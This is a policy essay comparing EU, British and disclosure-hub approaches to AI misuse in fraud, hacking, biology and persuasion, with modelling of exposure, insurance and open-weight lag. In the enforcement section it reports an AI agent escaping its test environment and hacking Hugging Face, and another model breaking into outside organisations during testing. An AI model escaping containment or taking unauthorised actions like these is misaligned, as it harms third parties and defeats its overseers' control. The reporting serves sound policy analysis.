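Refusals by the model have limited value against influence operations. In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI judged the effort to be large and sustained, so it evidently didn't depend on one company's chatbot.

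OpenAI's reports may understate the harm. The company can report only the operations it catches on its own services, and a careful operator could run an open-weight model on private computers. The most effective operations may also be the hardest to find. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that it stopped abusers before they did much damage.

A more serious worry is that chatbots now have the audience that propagandists lack. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. A company could train its chatbot to favour one side, either by choice or because a government forced it to. Taking down fake accounts would not address this, so someone would have to test the chatbot itself for political bias and publish the results.

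The table compares the three domains, with biology split between writing instructions and carrying them out.

| Skill | Measured uplift | Observed harm | Remaining chokepoint | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing biological protocols | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol for novices (AISI) | No known attack | Access to capable models without safeguards | AI companies; AISI tests their models |
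| Carrying out laboratory work | About 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, possibly no effect (Hong and colleagues) | No known attack | DNA orders, equipment and practical skill | In the US, NIST, research funders and the FBI; DNA suppliers |
| Deceiving fraud victims | AI phishing matched human experts in a small trial; no good measure of money lost | $893 million in US complaints that mention AI, 2025 | The payment and the receiving account | Banks, payment regulators, telephone companies and police |
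| Changing political views | Up to about 16 points out of 100 on average (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Some false stories and planted articles; little sign of changed votes | An audience, on social media or inside the chatbot | Social media platforms and AI companies; Ofcom for some online content in Britain |

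## EU model rules and British sector regulators

Banks, DNA suppliers and telephone companies can each guard their own chokepoint, but none of them oversees the company whose model has just become more dangerous. The European Union (EU) addresses this by putting duties on the model's developer, the common source of the risks. Britain asked each of its existing regulators to handle AI in its own sector. Researchers proposed a third design in 2024, in which one office would collect findings about dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond.

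An imagined case helps to compare the three. A month before a company plans to release a model, its testers find two new abilities. The model can break into a small firm's network without human help, and it can keep up a telephone scam for days in a cloned voice, using what the victim has already said. Both abilities come from the same improvement in following a long plan. Network defenders need to know about the first and banks about the second, preferably before the release.

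### The EU's duties on developers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if it is equally capable or has an equal impact.

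The number of calculations is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The threshold is now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

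The threshold can also miss small models that are useful to criminals. In the fraud tests by Mai and colleagues, a model with eight billion parameters had the highest predicted score for practical help. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7 × 10²³ calculations (6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²)), a fourteenth of the threshold.

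Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers an accepted way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other means.

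A company that does follow the Code sets levels of capability for each risk, tests which level its model has reached and leaves a margin for error. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the release date it normally has to give its reasons and test results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of this part of the Code, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

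- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Fraud isn't on this list or among the Code's further examples of risks to consider. Some fraud might count as harmful manipulation, since the Code's description of that risk includes deception and personalised targeting, and a phone scam aimed at a million pensioners would target a large population. But the description mentions harm to democracy and fundamental rights, not to people's savings.

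Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and one of the Code's examples is "economic security". A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most capable models, and much AI-assisted fraud doesn't require such a model. A company could therefore defend leaving fraud out.

In the imagined case, the company would have to compare the model's hacking skill with its own risk levels for cyber attack, add safeguards if necessary and report the results to the AI Office. It might never mention the telephone scams. The office could hear of them later, because the Code requires a company to report within 15 days of learning that its model has led to serious harm to property. But victims of a cloned voice rarely know which company's model produced it, so the company might never learn that its model was used. Even the report on hacking could arrive as late as the day of release,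 too late for hospitals and banks to prepare.

Other parts of the Act do touch on fraud. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to an AI, and AI-generated sound and images must carry machine-readable marks, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. A criminal won't disclose that a voice is fake, but a telephone or video service could check for the marks. This would work only if the criminal used a product that adds them and didn't remove them.

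### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict the model's sale in the EU. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

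Two incidents that summer led to the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

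OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

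The companies could argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because both happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the companies are right, a developer might be able to keep a dangerous model for its own use with little EU supervision.

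The EU's design also relies on a small office, whose staff can hardly be expert in viruses, network intrusion and persuasion at once. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the safety unit.

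The best reply is that the 36 people have only 5 to 15 developers to watch, which is about two to seven people for each developer, whereas a bank or health regulator has thousands of institutions to reach. A safeguard that one developer adds also protects the potential victims of all its customers, whatever their sector.

The office can also draw on outside help. A regulation in force since 10 August covers the appointment of independent experts to examine models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes how a panel of independent scientists can vote by simple majority to alert the Commission to a risky model. An alert could bring in a model that the threshold had missed, but only if it was as capable as those above the threshold, which would exclude a small model that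 was merely good at fraud.

### Britain's existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. Existing regulators would apply five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision. The Financial Conduct Authority would apply them to banks, for example, and the medicines regulator to medical devices. The government argued that risk depends on how people use AI, so a chatbot that helps with a medical diagnosis needs stricter rules than one that answers a clothes shop's customers.

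Officials expected some risks to fall between regulators, so they planned central functions within government. Staff would keep a register of AI risks across society, look ahead for new ones, find gaps between regulators' responsibilities and check whether the regulatory arrangement was working. They could advise regulators but not give them orders.

General-purpose models caused problems for this plan almost immediately. In February 2024 the government acknowledged that they didn't fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, which could leave some risks without an effective response. It set aside £10 million to build regulators' expertise in AI, which the House of Commons science committee called clearly insufficient. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, had already pointed out that large parts of the economy had only patchy regulation, including recruitment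 and the work of central government departments.

The second of those gaps has since become more pressing. In late 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had made it possible, though the investigation was not finished. His government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would tighten the rules for health, energy and water and make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised only to review whether the bill should also cover government services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

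The AI Security Institute does some of the same work for Britain as the AI Office does for the EU. It tests models when companies agree and tells ministers what it finds. It has no legal powers, so it can't demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. But it has recruited so well that the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter told the Commission to copy its hiring methods.

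In the imagined case, the institute could discover both skills if the company gave it the model in time. It has cyber security testers, and fraud and crime is one of the four priorities of its societal resilience team, according to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*. Once ministers knew, the National Cyber Security Centre could warn companies to make their networks more secure. The Financial Conduct Authority could press banks to hold more of the payments that look suspicious, and Ofcom could press telephone networks to block more scam calls.

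Britain would therefore be more likely than the EU to notice the fraud and to involve the banks. But none of these bodies could make the developer add a safeguard or delay the release by a month. If the company withheld the model from the institute, they might all learn of its new capabilities only when it was released.

The main objection to the British design is that it doesn't compel companies to cooperate. Supporters can answer that voluntary access has worked well so far, since the institute has tested leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that companies might share less if they feared a fine. But the EU's experience in October shows the risk of relying on voluntary cooperation, which fell short just when two companies had an embarrassing failure to explain.

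In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but no such law followed. By October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill the same month. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had since indicated that international principles should come first.

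Burnham set out those principles on 30 November. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, with four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

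These proposals are mostly about loss of control. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's directors had written to Burnham the day before that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Only the last guardrail mentions misuse, and it does not specify who would deal with a model that helps with both fraud and hacking. A new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, could be more useful in such cases if it brings together the ministers responsible for banks, policing and computer networks.

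### A hub for warnings

The third design borrows from software security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately. A coordinator such as CERT, the centre founded after the Morris worm, can then help to spread the fix before criminals hear of the flaw. In June 2024 researchers proposed a similar system for AI in the United States, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. ("Dual-use" here means useful for both good and harmful purposes.)

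Under this proposal, companies, government testers and independent researchers would report dangerous new capabilities to a federal coordinator. Some reports would be compulsory. The coordinator would pass the important ones to groups of defenders, each led by a named agency, so they could prepare before the public heard about the capability.

The proposal gives two examples. In the first, a company discovers before releasing a model that it has a hacking skill, and the government and AI developers use that skill to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the second, somebody improves a free biological design tool. The tool may be impossible to recall, but agencies can follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

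A hub could handle the imagined finding well. The company would report once, several weeks before the release. The coordinator would tell the cyber security agency about the hacking and the bank and telephone regulators about the scams. It could also warn them that the hacking can aid the scams, because customer records stolen from a network make a scam call more convincing.

The scams might still be missed, however. The proposal took its working definition from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which gave weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and escape from human control as examples. The researchers wanted to add skills such as deception and persuasion, which would cover much fraud. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead cautious companies to report too much and others too little.

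The United States has built some parts of such a hub. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In November 2024, the government's AI testers formed a taskforce with defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies. Its first members included no bank regulator or consumer protection agency.

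The Trump administration kept the testing body, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to make voluntary agreements with companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a centre where organisations could share warnings about AI-related security threats. The largest AI companies agreed that year to tell one another about worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which helps developers but not banks or hospitals. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave early warnings to some defenders, but the company chose who received them and they covered only cyber security.

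California has gone further towards compulsory reporting. A law signed in September 2025 requires developers of the largest models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the office can pass incident reports to other agencies. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers theft by deception, but only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This excludes separate scams run by people, even if there are thousands of them.

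A hub's main weakness is that it can only pass on warnings. A warning did not protect English hospitals from WannaCry, and a bank regulator might likewise hear about the scams and do nothing. The hub could also receive more trivial reports than it can handle, as the American clearing house for reports of online child abuse already has. And it would hold a list of the most dangerous things AI can do, which spies and criminals would want to steal.

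Supporters can reply that a hub is cheap and leaves the work to agencies that already have powers. Naming a lead agency for each danger also lets ministers know which one to question if it fails to act. The hub remains useful for open-weight models, which regulators can't recall once people have downloaded them.

The EU is well placed to add a hub to its model rules, since the AI Office already receives developers' reports. The Office would need to forward the relevant parts to national agencies, and the Code would need to name fraud. Forwarding could be slow to start because, according to Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would be their single point of contact.

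## Can defences organised by sector keep up?

Each of the older technologies eventually got a main defence, usually after years of harm. The table shows the answers to the four questions for every case, and how long that defence took to arrive.

| Case | How it does harm | Harm domains | Main chokepoint | Who defends | First serious harm to main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosion and its after-effects | One | Enriched uranium | Governments and international inspectors | 25 years (Hiroshima, 1945, to the Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect, 1970) |
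| Explosives | Blast and fragments | One | Makers, dealers and, later, sellers of ingredients | Police, explosives inspectors, airports | 2 years in Britain (1881 to 1883), 50 in the US (1920 to 1970) |
| Guns | A projectile | One | The licensed dealer | Police and, in the US, ATF | 5 years for machine guns (1929 to 1934), 12 for background checks (1981 to 1993) |
| Drones | Carrying a camera or load over a barrier | One mechanism, several kinds of harm | The radio link and the manufacturer's software | Prisons, airports, police, aviation regulators | 10 years (Ohio prison, 2015, to powers for local police, 2025) |
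| Malware | Running instructions the owner never agreed to | One | The software maker's patch | Software makers, response centres, lead agencies | 15 years (Morris worm, 1988, to monthly patches, 2003) |
| The internet | Connecting wrongdoers with victims, buyers and audiences | Several | Large platforms and payments | Platforms, banks, police and, in Britain, Ofcom | About 29 years (abuse images, 1996, to British platform duties, 2025) |
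| Made-to-order DNA | Infection | One | The DNA supplier | Suppliers, research funders, NIST | No known attack, but 24 years from the first virus made from scratch (2002) to enforceable US rules (2026) |
| General-purpose AI | Depends on the user's aim | At least four | Access to a capable model, then a different chokepoint in each domain | Developers and the defenders of every domain | Still under way |

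These times depend on the dates chosen. Guns had killed people for centuries before 1929, so the row for guns measures the responses to two shootings, the St Valentine's Day massacre and the attempt on President Reagan's life. Some individual measures came much faster. Australia's governments, for example, agreed on gun reforms 12 days after the Port Arthur massacre. But with any sensible choice of dates, the typical delay is still years rather than months.

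In most of these cases, somebody knew how to reduce the harm long before anyone was required to do it, and the delay lasted until somebody had the authority or the incentive to act. DNA suppliers could use screening software in the 2000s. Jammers could bring down drones years before American sheriffs could lawfully use them. Microsoft issued a patch that blocked the Slammer worm six months before the worm appeared.

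A patch or a radio receiver is useful in every sector that faces the same technology, so a defence developed in one sector can be used in the others. AI differs because the only point of control that sectors share is the model itself. A bank's payment checks, for example, do nothing to stop a virus. The internet is the nearest precedent, and it has the second-longest delay in the table even though its harms became serious years apart.

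### One team or four

Whether dangers are worse when they arrive together than one by one depends on who has to do the work. In an illustration with invented figures, four harm domains each need a year of specialist work, and each stays fully exposed until its work is done. One domain exposed for one year counts as one domain-year.

If four dangers arrive a year apart, each in a different domain, and each takes a team one year to deal with, a single shared team can finish each before the next appears. Total exposure is then 4 domain-years. If all four arrive at once, the shared team finishes the first after one year, the second after two, and so on, so total exposure rises to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domain-years. Four separate teams would keep the total at 4 in both cases because each can start immediately.

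| Arrival of new dangers | One shared team | Four separate teams |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 4 | 4 |
| One every six months | 7 | 4 |
| One every two months | 9 | 4 |
| All at once | 10 | 4 |

For a shared team, dangers that arrive two months apart are nearly as bad as dangers that arrive together. Anthropic's models made their jump in hacking in April 2026, and help with biological weapons became a serious question in June. The extra exposure also grows with the number of domains, since *n* simultaneous dangers leave *n*(*n* + 1)/2 domain-years of exposure instead of *n*. With eight domains, that is 36 domain-years instead of 8.

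A shared team could make things worse by dividing its time equally, because all four defences would then be ready only at the end of the fourth year, for a total of 16. It would do better to finish the most harmful domain first, though a minister under pressure from all four sectors may find that hard to justify.

Separate defences are an advantage when dangers arrive together, contrary to what critics of sector-by-sector defence might expect. Dangers that arrive together are harder to handle only where the sectors share experts, money or political attention. In practice they share quite a lot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write the standards for DNA screening, runs the competition in which HAWK was a candidate, and houses the government's AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Different staff do this work, but they all depend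 on NIST's budget. The sectors also share Congress, whose 535 members would have to extend DNA screening to private customers, tighten cyber security rules for water systems and decide who pays for AI-assisted fraud.

Governments also have a financial reason to share one team. Four teams cost four times as much, and if dangers really did arrive a year apart, each team would have nothing new to do for three years out of four. Merging them would therefore look like a good decision until the dangers arrived at the same time.

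The illustration leaves out learning. A team that has just defended one domain may defend the next one faster, especially if the two are similar. Hacking and fraud, for example, have much more in common than biology and fraud do.

### When the losses come together

Separate teams do not solve a second problem, which is that someone has to pay for the damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that yearly losses in each of four domains vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical year is from the average.) If every pair of domains has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

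√(4 + 12ρ)

If losses in the different domains are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total is 2. A bad year for fraud is often an ordinary year for cyber attack, so the variations partly cancel out. If ρ is 0.7, the standard deviation is about 3.5. The average loss is the same in both cases, but very bad years are more common when losses are correlated. If the totals follow a bell curve, losses at least 4 above the average occur about once in 44 years when the domains are independent and about once in 8 when ρ is 0.7.

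An official who studied each domain alone would see no difference between the two cases. They differ only in the total across all four domains, which matters to anyone who covers losses in all of them, such as a treasury or an insurer.

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI-related losses in different domains. The figure of 0.7 is similar to the correlations between AI models' test scores, but those compare one model with another, and losses also depend on criminals and defenders. Losses in different domains may not move together. In the British crime figures, fraud rose while computer misuse fell.

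### What insurers have found

Insurers pay for harm in almost every sector, so they have a commercial reason to find out whether AI losses will happen at the same time. Their business relies on losses being mostly independent. For example, few houses burn down in any one year, so the premiums on the other houses can cover the damage.

Shared AI models threaten that arrangement. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers most fear a single mistake by an AI provider that leads to "1,000 or 10,000 losses". In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own research body, judged generative AI against nine traditional tests of whether private companies can insure a risk. It failed three outright, including the one on the largest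 possible loss, and passed only one comfortably.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. Several insurers advertise cover for ordinary AI errors, such as a chatbot's false statements. None advertises cover for a failure in one model that leads to claims across many insurers at once. Investors could in principle take on that risk through a catastrophe bond, which pays out after a defined event such as a hurricane of a certain strength, but nobody has agreed on what event would trigger a payout for AI. The paper relied on public descriptions of policies, so it can't show what insurers would pay.

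Buying AI from different suppliers may not stop systems from failing together. A November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen distinguishes concentration, in which many companies rely on one provider, from correlation, in which apparently separate systems fail alike because they have similar data or decision logic. The research consisted of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so the findings are informed opinion, largely from a company that sells insurance (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*).

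There is much less evidence from actual claims. One in five insurance professionals in a Gallagher survey said their clients had already had losses linked to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026). Allianz's *AI Risk* describes losses as still lagging behind a fast-rising risk. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and found that most answers reflected opinion rather than data. The Zurich report illustrates dependence on shared technology with a faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, but that failure was not directly related to AI.

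Insurers' behaviour is also mixed, and many seem to be securing the right to exclude AI-related damage without having decided to use it. CSIS reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies, and that more than 60 insurers filed these requests in 2026. AIG, one of the companies that asked, says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In cyber insurance, companies such as QBE and Beazley have mostly clarified that existing cover applies.

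Nearly all of this concerns one model failing at many companies that use it. That is good reason to expect AI losses to spread across sectors, and Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports the reinsurance broker's warning that they could spread across countries too. But it is little evidence of whether criminals will cause more cyber, fraud and biological losses in the same year. Chubb comes closest to claiming they will, describing AI as a multiplier across its existing cyber, crime, directors' liability and general liability business, but gives no figures. Two specialists at the insurer TMHCC are more cautious. In Insurance Business' *How AI-fuelled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering*, they said that AI could speed up a cluster of cyber losses but was unlikely to be the only trigger, and that the diversity and resilience of companies'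 systems matter more.

Insurers could also help to prevent harm, and unlike most regulators they already work across sectors. American fire insurers founded the body that still writes model fire codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests helped make vehicles safer. CSIS wants insurers to do the same for AI by offering cover to companies that adopt good practices. To do this, they would need to know how their customers use AI, which at present they usually can't check. CSIS therefore also recommends an AI incident database at NIST, which would be useful but would add to the work of an already busy institute. Insurance can push a hospital to add a second login check, but it can't influence the criminals trying to get in, because they don't buy it.

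If private insurers withdraw, governments can cover the largest losses. Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993, a year after an IRA bomb at the Baltic Exchange in London, and the United States created a similar scheme the year after the September 2001 attacks. Both schemes were set up faster than almost every defence in the table, probably because property owners could not get cover and complained at once. They pay for rebuilding after an attack but do little to prevent further attacks.

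### Adaptation buffers

Defenders who know what is coming can prepare before the harm occurs. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this preparation time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when someone first demonstrates a dangerous capability, or can clearly foresee it, and ends when the capability is widely available.

The buffer exists because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of skill gets cheaper. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous computing centres. But to stop anyone from getting a particular skill, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, it has to watch more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and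 inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

Toner therefore rejects permanent restriction but supports temporary delay. Developers can extend the buffer by keeping new models private for a time. Researchers can start it earlier by forecasting that models will gain a skill or running uplift trials. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning about its Deep Research product, released in early 2025. That may have been premature, since the laboratory trial held that summer found no clear benefit for novices. But an early start on DNA screening costs little, and the American rules still did not arrive until November 2026.

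In the earlier illustration, a six-month buffer would cut each domain's exposure by half a year if everyone started work on the first day. The total would fall from 4 domain-years to 2 with four separate teams, but only from 10 to 8 with one shared team facing four simultaneous dangers, because most of the exposure in that case comes from dangers waiting in the queue. Delaying a model's release therefore removes a much larger share of the exposure in a country that already has specialists in each domain.

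Toner sees a similar limit to her own proposal. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances".

### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer is best measured for cyber attack, where AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer such simulations. It also did not tune the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

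A second Chinese model, Kimi K3, arrived in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16. That suggests a lag of about five months, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also finds that the results fit the earlier range. On a different set of tests, described in the security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so within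 months.

Price also affects how many attacks someone can attempt. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

If the lag holds, open-weight models should have matched April 2026's Claude Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warned that the lag might not predict how soon others would match such a large jump. Defenders had started slowly, and in May open-source maintainers were still receiving reports of serious flaws faster than they could fix them.

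The evidence for biology is weaker, and AISI says its cyber tests should not be used to infer a lag there. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in both fields and found that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in each and refused none of the dangerous tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did block some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than American models, and that people who run a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards. If the lag in biology is also at most seven months, open-weight models will match the biological skill of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, by January 2027, nine months before the American rules on DNA orders take full effect.

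The buffer of four to seven months is far shorter than any delay in the table. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because the delays run from the first serious harm and the buffer starts before it. Legislators also delayed partly because few people were dying. Still, a legislature that took ten years to pass a law on drones is unlikely to pass a new one in six months.

Agencies that already have the necessary powers can act within the buffer. The Transportation Security Administration issued compulsory cyber rules three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and a software company can patch its own product in days. The most useful laws are therefore those passed before anyone knows which capability will come next, such as laws that let bank or health regulators impose emergency security measures. But powers and patches only help if people use them in time, and English hospitals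 had left a two-month-old patch uninstalled before WannaCry.

### Exceptional rules or better defences

Derek Thompson accepts that a struggle between attack and defence is normal for a new technology, as with locks and lockpicks. He thinks AI may be different because it could soon improve itself and acquire new powers very fast. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He argues that dangers even the developers do not foresee justify extraordinary regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

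Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to him in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They think controlling who can use AI would lead step by step to licences for new models, limits on open-weight models and perhaps limits on where researchers may work. They would rather strengthen downstream defences by using AI to test the security of schools and hospitals, paying outsiders to find flaws in more than just technology companies' products, and tracking dangerous biological materials.

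Thompson is right that developers can't fully predict what a new model will do. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. But hacking was already a known risk, and the surprise was how good the model was at it and when. AISI had been testing models for hacking since 2023, and in 2025 the EU's code for developers listed cyber attacks, biological weapons and manipulation as risks. The code left out fraud, which was also a well-known danger. Exceptional powers over developers do not help much with unforeseen dangers if the officials who hold them check only for dangers already on a list.

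Testing before release is the strongest part of Thompson's case, because it can catch any kind of surprise. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept it. They rank voluntary testing among the less extraordinary measures and agree that, done well, it could give defenders more time. They disagree with Thompson about permanently stopping sales, and the short time open-weight models take to catch up supports their position. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American ban on selling a model would not cover. The United States has already used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to CSIS. Given the measured lag, that would keep the models' hacking skills scarce for a matter of months.

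Those months are useful if somebody spends them building other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan call restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and warn that its failure will do more damage if no other defences are in place. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against combining it with downstream defences, which is roughly what Toner proposes. Downstream defences can also be brittle. Protection against an engineered virus depends heavily on DNA suppliers, and one careless supplier could be enough for an attacker.

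### Does AI help every defender?

Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest point is that downstream defences work whatever the source of the attack. DNA screening, for example, also protects against people using models that no Western government controls.

But even a defence that applies to every attack can let more through when the number of attacks rises. If a bank stops 95 per cent of fraudulent payments, 50 out of 1,000 attempts succeed. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000, then 500 succeed, and the bank would have to stop 99.5 per cent to get back to 50. Defenders have to improve to keep the number of successful attacks from rising, so it matters whether AI helps them as much as it helps attackers.

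AI clearly helps defenders in cyber security, as automated bug-finding tools called fuzzers did before it. Organisations that are slow to install security fixes remain vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

AI helps defenders more slowly in biology. It can help design a vaccine or recognise a suspicious DNA order, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions. Attackers also face physical obstacles, which currently protect the public better than any AI-designed medicine does. If automated laboratories removed those obstacles before vaccine production became faster, attackers would gain more than defenders.

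Evidence on whether defences against fraud can keep up is poor. One bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a $1.5 million transfer, which shows little more than that such help is possible. Banks have the advantage of seeing millions of payments, while a fraudster sees only the responses of the people he contacts. But false alarms anger the bank's customers, and a fraudster loses little when an attempt fails.

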